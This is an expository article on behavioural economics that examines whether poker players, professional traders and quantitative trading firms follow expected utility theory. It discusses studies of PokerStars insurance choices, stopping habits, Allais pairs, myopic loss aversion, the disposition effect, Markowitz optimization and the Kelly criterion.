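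### The Pluribus hands

Haaf and colleagues looked for similar changes in the 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. Every player started each hand with the same number of chips, so the last result did not affect how much anyone could bet. They considered only whether a player folded or continued in the first round of betting. They fitted a model separately to hands that followed a win, a loss, or a result involving little more than the forced bets. The model had one number for risk aversion and another for how reliably the player chose the option with the higher estimated utility.

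When pooled into a single average player, the professionals appeared more risk-seeking and less consistent after both wins and losses. After losses, Pluribus's estimated risk aversion rose about 2.5-fold, and it folded 8 percentage points more often. Its estimated risk aversion barely changed after wins.

The result for Pluribus is a good reason to distrust the result for the human players. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents, and losing a hand could not upset it. If a method finds a large change of attitude in a player like that, it is probably detecting something else, possibly an effect of seating. The deal rotates, so a player who posts the big blind in one hand posts the small blind in the next. Seats differ both in how often they lead to large wins and losses and in which cards are worth playing, so the result of one hand can be related to the right decision in the next even if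 the player's attitude to risk stays the same.

The model accounted for seating only through poor estimates. A neural network predicted with 58% accuracy whether a player would win the hand. Predicting a loss every time in a six-player game would be right about five times in six, so the network did worse than that unless the researchers balanced their test data. Haaf and colleagues acknowledge the low explanatory power of their estimates. They argue that the errors should affect all three conditions alike, but concede that this would not hold if players face systematically different choices after wins and losses.

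### A sure payment or a known gamble

A better test became possible in August 2019, when the site PokerStars began offering a form of insurance. When two players remain and at least one has bet all their chips, no further betting is possible. Both show their cards, and the outcome then depends only on luck. The screen displays the size of the pot and each player's chance of winning it. Each player can then gamble on the outcome or accept a sure payment equal to 99% of their expected winnings. Players who don't choose within 12 seconds gamble by default. Neither player's decision affects the other's payoff.

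In one example, the pot is $2.79 after the site's usual fee, with one card to come. Eight of the 40 unseen cards would give the underdog the winning hand, a 20% chance. The site offers the underdog 0.99 × 0.20 × $2.79 = $0.55 and the favorite $2.21.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues collected 4,450,585 of these choices by 83,219 players between January 2020 and June 2021. The game was Omaha, which resembles hold'em but gives each player four private cards. The gambles had a mean expected value of $62.39 and a median of $13.37. The players did not have to guess what an opponent held, estimate a probability or calculate an expected value.

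Players took the insurance 17.1% of the time. Favorites, the players more likely to win, took it 20.0% of the time, and underdogs took it 14.2% of the time. Every pot had one favorite and one underdog, so both figures come from the same pots, and the two players' gambles had the same variance. The gap between the two rates was 1.5 percentage points when the players' chances were nearly equal and 8.7 points when the favorite's chance was 90% or more.

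The researchers interpret this as skewness preference. An underdog's gamble has a small chance of a large gain (positive skewness), and players tend to keep it. A favorite's gamble has a small chance of a large loss (negative skewness), and players are more willing to pay to avoid it. To compare groups, the researchers estimated how much the insurance rate falls when skewness rises by one standard deviation, with expected value and variance held constant. Lowering the chance of winning from 80% to 20% raises skewness by about 1.3 standard deviations.

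| Group | Share of choices insured | Fall per standard deviation of skewness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 17.1% | 2.3 |
| Up to 421 such choices | 16.0% | 1.3 |
| More than 421 such choices | 18.2% | 3.3 |
| Lost money overall | 19.4% | 2.9 |
| Made money overall | 11.4% | 1.1 |
| More than 13,861 hands, lost money | 23.2% | 4.9 |
| More than 13,861 hands, made money | 10.6% | 1.0 |
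| Pots above $100 | 11.7% | 1.6 |

Experience alone did not bring players closer to expected utility. Those with more than 421 choices insured 22.0% of the time as favorites and 14.2% as underdogs, compared with 17.9% and 14.2% for less experienced players. Success made a larger difference. The 811 players who had played many hands and made money, the closest in these data to professionals, insured less than half as often as experienced players who lost money, and skewness affected them about a fifth as much. The skewness effect was still clear in this group, and it also appeared in pots above $100, where favorites insured 13.7% of the time and underdogs 9.7%.

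### Why a fixed threshold breaks expected utility

A player who cares only about expected value should always refuse the insurance, because it costs 1%. A risk-averse player might accept it, but should be more inclined to do so as the underdog, because both players in a pot face the same variance while an 80% favorite pays four times the fee of a 20% underdog. With logarithmic utility, for instance, insurance is worthwhile only once the pot exceeds about 2.5% of the player's other wealth for a 20% chance of winning, or about 10% for an 80% chance.

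This holds for every risk-averse utility function. Let u(0) = 0 be the utility of winning nothing, x the pot and p the chance of winning it. Insurance is better when

u(0.99px) > p·u(x), or equivalently u(0.99px)/p > u(x).

A concave utility function flattens as wealth rises, so the average utility per dollar of the sure payment cannot rise as p rises. The left side of the second inequality is that average multiplied by 0.99x, so it cannot rise either. If a player should insure a pot at one probability of winning, they should also insure it at every lower probability. A player who is risk-seeking at all levels of wealth should never insure. As a group, the players insured more often when they were favorites, which is the opposite of what risk aversion requires.

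A utility function could also be concave in some places and convex in others, which might explain a player's choices for one size of pot. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues also rule this out, as long as the player follows the same rule for pots of every size. They consider a player who gambles whenever the chance of winning is below some threshold t, which is less than 1/2, and insures otherwise. They then compare the pots x and 2x at a probability p between t/2 and t.

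- With a chance 2p of winning x, the player insures, because 2p is above t. So u(1.98px) ≥ 2p·u(x).
- With a chance p of winning 2x, the player gambles, because p is below t. The sure payment is again 1.98px, so p·u(2x) > u(1.98px).

Together these give p·u(2x) > 2p·u(x), so u(2x) > 2u(x), and the larger pot is worth more than twice the smaller one. But the player also insures an even chance of winning 2x, since 1/2 is above t, so u(0.99x) ≥ ½u(2x). Since x is worth at least as much as 0.99x, u(2x) can be at most 2u(x), which contradicts the first result.

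With a threshold of 40%, p = 30% and a smaller pot of $100, the three choices look like this:

| Gamble | Sure payment | Player's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $100 | $59.40 | Insure | u(59.40) ≥ 0.6u(100) |
| 30% chance of $200 | $59.40 | Gamble | 0.3u(200) > u(59.40) |
| 50% chance of $200 | $99.00 | Insure | u(99) ≥ 0.5u(200) |

The first two rows imply that $200 is worth more than twice as much as $100, and the third implies that it isn't.

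A preference for positive skewness is, by itself, consistent with expected utility. For example, if two gambles have the same mean and variance, someone with logarithmic utility prefers the one with a small chance of a large gain to the one with a small chance of a large loss. But no single utility function can explain a player who switches between insuring and gambling based only on the chance of winning, regardless of the size of the pot.

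### From averages to individuals

The proof concerns a player with a strict threshold, and the data do not show that any particular player has one. A minority of players could have caused the rise in the average from 14.2% to 20.0%, while everyone else gambles every time, as a maximizer of expected value would.

The estimated effect of skewness stayed at 2.3 percentage points when the researchers compared each player only with themselves, so favorites do not insure more often than underdogs just because cautious players wait for strong cards. The effect was larger when the researchers left out players who always or never insured. If every player had a fixed utility function and was either risk averse or risk-seeking throughout, this pattern should not appear, because no player would insure more readily as the favorite.

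Inattention might explain part of this pattern. Insuring requires a click within 12 seconds, and favorites may be more likely to click because their payment is larger. The researchers controlled for the gamble's expected value, and the pattern persisted in large pots, so inattention to small sums is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The displayed probabilities are also slightly misleading when the two players might split the pot, which happened in 6.6% of these hands. But a possible split affects both players' gambles equally, and excluding the hands that ended in a split hardly changed the result.

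The published analysis reports averages and regressions, which don't show how many players violate expected utility. Counting them would require checking each player's whole record for sets of choices that no utility function fits. This looks feasible, since 1,941 players had each made more than 421 choices.

Loss aversion explains part of the pattern. Players may treat the money they put into the pot as a reference point. Favorites who accept the insurance usually get back more than they put in, while underdogs who accept usually lock in a loss. Loss aversion can be separated from the effect of skewness because money left by players who folded sometimes makes an underdog's sure payment larger than their contribution. Among players with a 30% to 50% chance of winning, 18.2% insured when the payment exceeded their contribution and 13.3% when it did not. Controlling for this reduced the effect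 of skewness from 2.3 percentage points to 0.9, which was still highly significant.

Loss aversion of this kind is still inconsistent with maximizing expected utility over total wealth. The money already in the pot is gone whichever option the player takes, so how much of it was theirs should not matter.

### The cost of the insurance

The fee is 1% of expected winnings, and players paid it in about a sixth of cases. If they had insured large and small pots equally often, the fees would have come to about 0.17% of their expected winnings in these hands. They insured large pots less often, so the fees came to less, about 0.13% or 8 cents per choice, according to a rough calculation that treats pots above and below $100 separately.

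A player faced such a choice about once every 40 hands, so the insurance cost roughly 20 cents per 100 hands. Players in these games lost an average of $8.88 per 100 hands to the site's ordinary fee on pots, so the violation is trivial by this measure. The 20 cents overstates the loss for anyone whose wealth was small enough to make the insurance worth having. A player who accepted every offer would pay several times as much without violating any axiom.

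The low cost might also explain why winning players keep the habit. Someone who insures 10.6% of the time gives up about 0.1% of their expected winnings in these hands, far too little to notice among the usual swings in their results.

### Stopping when ahead

A player's habits about when to stop could cost more, because they affect how much the player plays and in what state of mind. Lambrecht (last revised November 2025) studied these habits in two-player hold'em tournaments on PokerStars from late 2016 and early 2017. Both players pay an entry fee, start with the same number of chips, and play until one of them has all the chips. This format avoids the main problems with the earlier studies of quitting, because players can't leave halfway with their winnings, and each match is against a new opponent, so a weak opponent is no reason to stay.

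Lambrecht studied the most active 1% of players in each of three formats, 623 players in total. A session was a series of matches with breaks of less than an hour between them. For each player, Lambrecht tested whether they were more likely to end a session when ahead or when behind, and counted only differences significant at the 1% level. Players in hyper-turbo matches get a third as many chips and less time to think, so luck matters more.

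| Format and entry fee | Players | Stop more when behind | No clear pattern | Stop more when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $3.50 | 148 | 11.5% | 70.3% | 18.2% |
| Hyper-turbo, $3.50 | 383 | 8.6% | 81.2% | 10.2% |
| Hyper-turbo, $60 | 92 | 1.1% | 85.9% | 13.0% |

If results never influenced when players stopped, the test would classify only about 1% of them by mistake, so results do influence a minority of players. Results may also have a weaker influence on many of the unclassified players. In Lambrecht's simulations of players with 100 sessions each, the test detected nearly all of those whose chance of continuing differed by 20 percentage points between being ahead and being behind, but only 35% to 41% of those with a difference of ten points.

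Lambrecht measured skill with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and rise or fall after each match depending on the result and the opponent's rating. More skilled players were more likely to stop when ahead, and less skilled players were more likely to stop when behind. The simulations suggest that this link isn't a by-product of skilled players winning more often.

Stopping when behind can be sensible. A losing session may be a sign that the player is tired or playing badly, and many of the players with this habit seem to have had no advantage over their opponents. Lambrecht estimates that they won about 50% of their matches, which loses money after the site takes 2% to 6% of the prize pool, so skipping a match saves them money on average.

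Stopping when ahead is harder to justify. Players with this habit won more matches than others overall, but their estimated win rate fell from roughly 53.7% to 52.9% when they started a match behind for the session. Players without the habit showed no such decline. The drop matters because professional margins are thin. If the site takes 4%, a player who wins 53.7% of matches earns about 3% of the entry fee per match, and one who wins 52.9% earns about half that. Lambrecht puts the fall in expected profit at roughly 30% to 50%.

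These players therefore quit when their matches were most profitable and kept going when they were least profitable. They still made money on average when they continued while behind, so the mistake, if it is one, is more in stopping early on good days. A player who values free time may have good reasons to stop at some point, but being a few dollars ahead does not seem to be one of them. Lambrecht suggests that skilled players may have an implicit income target for the session and play until they reach it. They may also see a loss as a temporary setback that better play will reverse, and their frequent recoveries would reinforce this belief.

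Lambrecht found no significant difference in total profit between players with either habit and the rest, after allowing for skill and the number of matches played, but luck could easily hide a modest reduction in profit.

The decline while chasing losses was also no longer statistically significant when Lambrecht counted matches up to two hours apart as part of the same session. Lambrecht suggests this is because a break of one to two hours may be enough for a player to recover. But the estimated decline seems to have stayed almost the same size and only become less certain, so the result is weak evidence that breaks help.

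Stopping when ahead also produces many sessions that end in a small win and a few that end in a large loss, and Lambrecht found that the sessions of more skilled players were more negatively skewed. The Omaha players, including the winning ones, were more willing to pay to avoid this kind of gamble. The studies cover different people and games, so they don't prove that anyone holds both attitudes. Still, a taste for positive skewness would not lead skilled players to stop when ahead, and Lambrecht thinks the negative skew in their results is unintentional.

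## Do professional traders obey the axioms of expected utility?

Professional traders have as much practice with risk as poker professionals, and economists have tested them more directly. In the early 2000s, John List and Michael Haigh ran two standard laboratory experiments with traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, where people still traded futures and options face to face. The traders followed expected utility more closely than students in one experiment and less closely in the other.

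### An Allais pair on the trading floor

List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, used the small Allais pair described earlier, in which the safer options are a sure $7 and then a 25% chance of $7. Thirty students and 54 traders made both choices, and a random draw picked which of the two would pay. Abel (2023), in *The quantum foundations of utility and value*, reprints the counts:

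| First choice | Second choice | Students | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Safer | 4 (13%) | 8 (15%) |
| Safer | Riskier (Allais's pattern) | 13 (43%) | 7 (13%) |
| Riskier | Safer | 3 (10%) | 9 (17%) |
| Riskier | Riskier | 10 (33%) | 30 (56%) |

Independence rules out the choices in the two middle rows, which 53% of the students and 30% of the traders made. Most of the students' violations were in Allais's direction, while the traders' were split about equally between the two directions, as they would be if people with consistent preferences sometimes made mistakes. The traders' two answers were also more closely related. Of the 15 who took the sure $7, eight chose the safer gamble second, compared with nine of the other 39. The students' first answers did not help predict their second.

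The even split could also come from real violations of independence. Because a random draw decided which choice counted, the two inconsistent rows offer the same overall chances: 50% for $7, 10% for $10 and 40% for nothing. Those chances are an even mixture of what the top and bottom rows offer, and someone who obeys independence can't prefer a mixture to both of its parts. Abel argues in *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles* that the traders did see the two choices as one combined gamble, while the students took them one at a time. If so, some of the 16 inconsistent traders may have wanted a middle amount of risk and had no reason to care which of the two rows gave it to them. The counts can't distinguish this preference from carelessness.

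The traders also looked less consistent when separate groups faced each choice. Eight of 27 took the sure $7 in the first, and three of another 27 took the safer gamble in the second. If everyone obeyed independence, the two shares should be about equal. The gap of 19 percentage points is nearly as large as the students' 22, although with so few people either gap could be due to chance. List and Haigh conclude only that both groups show some Allais-type behavior and that the traders show it less often.

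The experiment was also a fairly easy test of expected utility, because it used low, real payoffs, and Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the paradox is more likely with high, hypothetical ones. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with traders at higher stakes.

### Betting one round or three rounds at a time

The second experiment concerns myopic loss aversion, which combines loss aversion with a habit of judging results over short periods. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler proposed it in 1995 to explain why investors hold bonds when stocks have earned so much more. Over a day, stocks fall almost as often as they rise, so a loss-averse investor who checks daily feels the pain of a loss far more often than one who checks once a decade.

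Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, tested 54 people from the exchange and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, each participant received 100 units and chose how many to bet. The bet had a 1/3 chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 2/3 chance of losing it, so each unit bet earned 1/6 of a unit on average. Half the participants bet one round at a time and saw each result before betting again. The other half chose one amount to bet in each of the next three rounds, then learned only the combined result.

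A unit was worth four cents to a trader and one cent to a student, so a trader could bet at most $4 a round. Someone maximizing expected utility over total wealth would have little reason to bet less than that. Even with logarithmic utility, they would bet the full $4 in a single round if they had more than $60 in total wealth.

Loss aversion gives a different answer. If a person counts losses k times as heavily as gains, one round is worth (2.5 − 2k)/3 per unit bet, which is positive only if k is below 1.25. Three rounds together have four possible results:

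| Wins in three rounds | Probability | Total result per unit bet each round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/27 | +7.5 |
| 2 | 6/27 | +4 |
| 1 | 12/27 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 8/27 | −3 |

One win in three rounds is enough to come out ahead, so the chance of a loss drops from 67% to 30%. The bundle is worth (37.5 − 24k)/27, which is positive when k is below about 1.56. A person with k = 1.4 would therefore refuse a single round but accept three.

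Traders and students both bet more when they bet three rounds at a time, and the increase was larger among traders. In three further rounds, participants bet with what they had already earned.

| | One round at a time | Three at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Traders, average bet out of 100 | 45.6 | 74.3 |
| Students, average bet out of 100 | 50.9 | 62.5 |
| Traders, share of own earnings bet | 39% | 60% |
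| Students, share of own earnings bet | 41% | 49% |

Haigh and List had expected experience to weaken the bias. There is little doubt that the traders have it, since their bets rose by 63% when only the grouping of the rounds changed. The evidence that they have it more strongly than students is weaker. Grouping the rounds raised the traders' bets by about 17 units more than the students', but a rough calculation that counts each person once gives this difference a standard error of up to 11. The "traders" also included clerks and exchange employees, although Haigh and List found no statistical difference between these groups.

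The general effect has held up in newer and larger experiments. Some researchers had suspected that it appears only in artificial gambles like this one, which offers a chance to win two and a half times the stake. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, tested more than 2,000 people online. They changed the design in five ways, including smaller returns, compounding and longer horizons, and found myopic loss aversion throughout. Their participants were not traders, so the comparison between professionals and students still rests on Haigh and List's small groups.

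The original design also changes two things at once, because people who bet on three rounds together see results less often and make fewer decisions. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2025), by the same team, separated the two in two large studies and found that how often people could revise their investments mattered much more than how often they saw results. This casts doubt on the usual advice to look at one's portfolio less often.

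### Currency traders on a new platform

Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, studied traders in a setting closer to their ordinary work. A technology firm called Normann was trying out a trading platform, and the researchers invited professional currency traders to test it without telling them it was an experiment. Each trader began with a balance of £1 million on the platform and had two weeks to buy and sell a fund that tracked the US dollar. Every £500 of profit earned £1 of credit on a related platform. The average participant earned £1,010 in credit, more than a third of the group's average salary for two weeks.

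Half the traders saw prices updated every second and half every four hours, but everyone could trade at any time. Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders with second-by-second updates held 27.4% of their portfolio in the fund, while those with four-hour updates held 36.4%. The second group also made 53% more profit, about £616,000 against £402,000 on the platform. Traders with more years in the market were no less affected.

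The difference in profit is a poor guide to what the bias costs in a real market. The researchers built the fund to rise by making each upward movement 2.5% larger than the dollar's movement would imply. They expected a gain of about 17% over two weeks, but the fund gained 236% on average because of one exceptional week, so traders who held more of it were bound to earn more. If the fund had fallen, the traders who watched every second would have lost less.

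It is also unclear whether the traders' preferences explain the difference in holdings. Nobody told them the fund's expected return, so they had to learn it from prices, and one group saw about 1,555 prices on average while the other saw 14. The groups' holdings diverged only in the last three days. If a four-hourly chart made the upward trend easier to see, traders who saw it could sensibly have held more of the fund with the same attitude to risk. The sample also shrank from 342 registrations to 151 traders in the analysis, partly because many never logged in.

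Traders who saw new prices less often may have made fewer decisions, even though both groups were equally free to trade, because a trader who sees no new price for four hours has little reason to reconsider. This could explain the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that decisions matter more than feedback.

### Measuring gains and losses separately

The researchers in these experiments inferred loss aversion from how groups bet. A more direct method is to ask each person for the amounts that would make two gambles equally attractive, then work out the shape of their utility function from the answers, without assuming a formula for it. *Parameter-free measurement of the utility function and loss aversion under prospect theory* (2007) applied such a method, developed by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues, to portfolio managers. Their utility was concave for gains and convex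 for losses, as in laboratory samples. They were loss averse, but the median manager was less so than the median student.

Later measurements on private bankers and fund managers gave similar results. These professionals avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses, which violates expected utility over total wealth. Their utility for losses was only slightly convex, but prospect theory can still explain the risk seeking because it also allows people to underweight large probabilities, which makes a likely loss easier to accept. Their loss aversion was again weaker than laboratory studies usually find. A substantial minority focused on gains and largely ignored losses, so not all departures from expected utility were toward caution.

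*Higher Order Risk Attitudes of Financial Experts* (2022) found that 173 traders, analysts and other finance staff were more risk-seeking than the comparison samples. This doesn't show whether they obey the axioms, because a greater taste for risk doesn't violate any of them.

Losses also seem to distort traders' judgment in some tasks but not others. *Information Cascades* describes an experiment in which people had to combine a private clue with what they could infer from earlier participants' choices. Professionals from the Chicago exchange judged the quality of others' information better than students did. The students behaved differently when they faced losses instead of gains, and the professionals did not. The most myopic bettors came from the same exchange, so this result may hold only for problems that are mainly about inference.

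### Selling winners and keeping losers

The best-known bias among investors is the disposition effect, a tendency to close winning positions sooner than losing ones. The usual measure is the share of winning positions an investor closes minus the share of losing positions. Someone who closes five of ten winning positions and three of ten losing ones scores 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Prospect theory offers an obvious explanation: people avoid risk after a gain and seek it after a loss, so they sell winners and hold losers. An expected utility maximizer should ignore the purchase price, except where it affects taxes or helps predict future prices.

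If a price that has risen tends to fall back, selling winners and waiting for losers to recover is profitable. Guenther and Lordan (2023), in *When the disposition effect proves to be rational*, tested whether professionals adjust to this. They showed 193 traders, most of whom dealt in commodities, ten price charts of real securities. For each chart, the traders learned their hypothetical entry price and whether they were long (profiting if the price rose) or short (profiting if it fell), then decided whether to keep or close the position. After five charts, everyone read a warning that investors tend to sell winners too early and hold losers too long.

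| | Prices that later reversed | Prices that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect before the warning | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Disposition effect after the warning | −0.04 | −0.36 |
| Average five-week return before the warning | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Average five-week return after the warning | −0.60% | 0.93% |

Before the warning, the traders showed the disposition effect on charts where it was profitable and the opposite behavior on charts where that was profitable. Guenther and Lordan conclude that the traders were rational on average. The warning shifted their behavior in the same direction on both kinds of chart, which raised five-week returns on one kind and lowered them on the other.

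Expecting prices to reverse can produce both halves of the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers. Suppose a price has risen and a trader expects it to fall back. The trader should close a long position, which is a winner, and keep a short one, which is a loser. Neither decision requires any special feeling about gains and losses, so a record of selling winners isn't enough on its own to show that a trader violates expected utility.

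The evidence that these traders were rational is weaker than the sample size suggests. Guenther and Lordan classified a security as mean reverting if its price moved one way before the decision and the other way in the following five weeks, which nobody could know at the time. Tesla and Bitcoin ended up in the mean-reverting group, while wheat and coffee did not, although commodities are the standard example of prices that revert. The result therefore shows only that the traders guessed the next five weeks' price movements better than chance on ten charts. All 193 saw the same ten, so a hunch shared by many of them that happened to be right would give the same result. The choices were hypothetical, apart from a £250 prize for the best performance. The pattern was also weaker among traders with more than seven years' experience, at +0.11 and −0.13, neither clearly different from zero, whereas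 it should have been stronger if the market drove out traders who couldn't tell the two situations apart.

*Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) supports the idea that beliefs cause the bias, but suggests that those beliefs are irrational. Its experiment measured the beliefs of 237 financial professionals separately from their attitudes to gains and losses. Of these professionals, 34% showed the disposition effect, apparently mainly because they changed their beliefs too little when they learned how their asset had performed.

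For example, an asset may be equally likely to be strong, rising in 60% of weeks, or weak, rising in 40%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is strong is 60% after one rise and 40% after one fall. A trader who moves only to 52% or 48% will be too ready to sell after a rise and too ready to hold after a fall. This trader's ranking of gambles may still satisfy the axioms perfectly. The trader's beliefs are inconsistent over time, and the remedy would be better forecasting practice, not a different attitude to loss.

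### Small stakes and a trader's living

The Chicago experiments paid reasonably well. In the betting experiment the median trader earned about $40 in 25 minutes, and officials at the exchange had considered $30 for half an hour enough. But little money depended on each decision. An inconsistent pair of answers to the Allais questions cost 12.5 cents in expectation, because each choice had only an even chance of counting. The traders who bet round by round gave up about 36 cents a round by not betting everything. People may not think hard about such small sums. Inattention could account for scattered errors in the Allais task, but it doesn't easily explain why traders bet so much more when the rounds were grouped in threes.

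By Rabin's argument, small stakes are in one respect the harder test of expected utility. Caution at $4 shows that traders judge a bet separately from the rest of their wealth. It doesn't show how they would treat a position worth a year's salary. The stakes on the currency platform were larger, but those traders could win money and not lose it, even in a bad fortnight.

Traders also face pressures at work that the experiments leave out. Most trade other people's capital and can lose their jobs after a run of losses, so a trader may benefit from cutting back after a bad day even when the firm would prefer otherwise. That habit could carry over to a laboratory bet, where it makes no sense. The experimental results would then be evidence that the habit exists, but not that it is a mistake on the trading floor.

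There is some evidence that loss aversion hurts professional investors at work. *Loss Aversion Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors* compares surveys of mutual fund managers with their records and reports that the more loss-averse managers took less downside risk, earned lower risk-adjusted returns, and were more likely to lose their contracts. These are correlations, and managers whose jobs are already in danger may become more afraid of losses. If loss aversion does cause managers to lose their jobs, those who remain in the profession should be less loss averse, but neither the Chicago bettors nor the experienced currency traders showed much sign of that. Firms can reduce the effect of the bias themselves by setting formal rules for the size of each trade, which leaves individual traders less to decide.

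## Do quantitative trading firms maximize expected utility?

Quantitative trading firms leave individual traders even less to decide. Their researchers write programs that forecast returns, choose trades and set the size of each one, so explicit optimization is part of their daily work. Peter Brown, the chief executive of Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful of these firms, said in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023) that all its funds aim to maximize return at an acceptable level of risk. This is close to maximizing expected utility, but not quite the same. People also choose what the program maximizes, limit what it can do and occasionally overrule it.

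### From a forecast to an order

Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024) describe how such a program turns forecasts into trades in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, and some of them have used the method on real portfolios. Suppose a fund with $1 billion forecasts that a stock will earn 0.5% more than cash over the next few days, after the cost of selling it again. Buying $10 million should then earn $50,000 more than cash, before the costs of buying. But the buyer pays, say, 0.05% more than the midpoint of the quoted prices, or $5,000. A large order also pushes the price up as it uses up the cheapest offers. In Boyd and colleagues' approximation, doubling an order multiplies this second cost by about 2.8. If the stock's daily volatility is 2% and $400 million of it changes hands each day, the second cost is about $31,600 for a $10 million order.

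| Order | Forecast gain | Cost of the spread | Cost of moving the price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $25,000 | $2,500 | $11,200 | $11,300 |
| $9 million | $45,000 | $4,500 | $27,000 | $13,500 |
| $20 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $89,400 | $600 |

The most profitable order is $9 million. The program also allows for the risk that the order adds, which depends on what else the fund owns. Position limits may then reduce the order. If the fund may hold at most 2% of its money in one stock and already has $15 million in this one, it can buy only $5 million more, and gives up about $2,200 of expected profit. Finally, a person may intervene. Brown said that Renaissance does this rarely, when people there think the model underestimates the risk of something happening in the world.

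### Return minus risk

The economist Harry Markowitz proposed the usual objective in 1952. In its most popular form, the program chooses the portfolio that maximizes

E(R) − γ Var(R)

where R is the portfolio's return, E(R) is its expected value, Var(R) is its variance and γ is a number that sets how much the investor dislikes risk. To calculate the two terms, the program needs a forecast return for every asset, a forecast of how much each one will fluctuate, and a forecast of how closely they will move together. Another version maximizes expected return while keeping risk below a target, which is nearer to Brown's description.

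This objective agrees exactly with expected utility when returns are normally distributed and the investor's utility is u(R) = 1 − e^(−aR). The portfolio with the highest expected utility is then the one that maximizes E(R) − (a/2)Var(R). In other cases the objective is an approximation, and Markowitz and Haim Levy argued in 1979 that it is a very good one.

Mean-variance optimization can still go badly wrong when returns are lopsided. Suppose γ is 2, and someone offers a free ticket to a fund that holds only cash, with a 1% chance of doubling the fund's money. The ticket raises the expected return by 0.01 and the variance by 0.0099, so the fund's score falls by 0.0098 and the program rejects the ticket, which nobody who prefers more money to less would do. Boyd and colleagues report that a more elaborate method, which allows for lopsided returns, gave no better results on practical problems.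 That is reassuring for diversified stock portfolios, but less so for a firm that sells insurance against market crashes, where variance may be a poor guide to the rare large loss.

### Errors in the forecasts

A program that maximizes this objective perfectly can still choose a poor portfolio, because it treats the forecasts as exact. For example, if two stocks each have a true expected return of 5% and 20% volatility, with a correlation of 0.95 between them, a fully invested fund with γ = 2 should split its money equally between them. If the fund forecasts 6% for one and 4% for the other, the program will put 175% of the fund's money in the first stock and short the second by 75%. Compared with the equal split, this portfolio has more risk and higher borrowing costs but the same true expected return.

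DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested how much estimation errors matter. They compared 14 optimizing methods with a rule that ignores forecasts and divides the money equally among the assets. No method consistently beat equal weighting across seven datasets, although several had been designed to reduce the effect of estimation error. For a portfolio of 25 US stocks, they calculated that the basic optimizing method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting.

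The result held up when Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. *Why naive 1/N diversification is not so naive* examines ways to beat the rule, including combining it with optimized portfolios. But these comparisons mostly use past returns to forecast future ones, while a quantitative firm's business is finding better forecasts. They show that optimization helps little without good forecasts, but not how good the firms' forecasts are.

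Boyd and colleagues simulated a firm with a small forecasting advantage. For each of 74 large US stocks, they made forecasts by adding noise to the stock's actual return over the following week, enough that the forecasts had the right direction only 52.1% of the time. The table gives the results over about 17 years, including the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the interest rate divided by volatility.

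| Method | Yearly return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 14.1% | 20.1% | 0.66 | 50.5% |
| Basic optimization | 3.7% | 14.5% | 0.19 | 78.9% |
| With limits on each position | 20.2% | 11.5% | 1.69 | 30.0% |
| With a limit on total positions | 22.9% | 11.9% | 1.86 | 14.9% |
| With all the recommended changes | 38.6% | 8.7% | 4.32 | 7.0% |

No real fund could have earned these returns, because the forecasts contain information from the future and the sample includes only stocks that survived the whole period. The comparison between the methods is more useful. Adding a limit cannot raise the expected score that the program calculates, yet here it greatly improved the results, because the extreme positions it ruled out depended on small differences between unreliable forecasts. A careful expected utility maximizer would have achieved roughly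 the same effect by trusting the forecasts less.

### The Kelly criterion

A firm also has to decide how much to bet overall. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a rule for this in 1956: bet the share of wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth on heads multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss, so the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

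g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 bets.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wealth | 0.0150 | $2,280 | $9,500 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | $10,500 | $3.2 million |
| 30% | 0.0147 | $2,090 | $980 million |
| 40% | −0.0024 | $12 | $270 billion |

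The average outcome keeps rising with the stake because of a few very lucky runs, while the typical bettor who stakes 40% loses half their money. Betting half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth, and betting twice the Kelly stake eliminates the growth entirely.

This asymmetry favors betting less when the odds are uncertain. If the true chance of heads is 55%, a bettor who believes it is 60% and stakes 20% has a growth rate of almost zero. Staking 10% instead gives a growth rate of 0.0050 per bet, the highest possible with that coin. Ziemba and MacLean (2011) warn that Kelly stakes are very sensitive to errors in estimated average returns, which can lead to overbetting and even bankruptcy.

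Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a smaller stake for a Kelly bettor, though. Someone who thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 55% or 65% should still stake 20%, because expected log wealth depends only on the average of the two. But estimates tend to be too high. A firm that searches thousands of possible signals and trades on the best-looking ones will pick many that were just lucky in the past. According to Downey's *Why fractional Kelly?*, Edward Thorp, the mathematician who brought Kelly's rule to blackjack and then to finance, also gave this tendency to overestimate the chance of winning as his main reason for betting less than the full amount.

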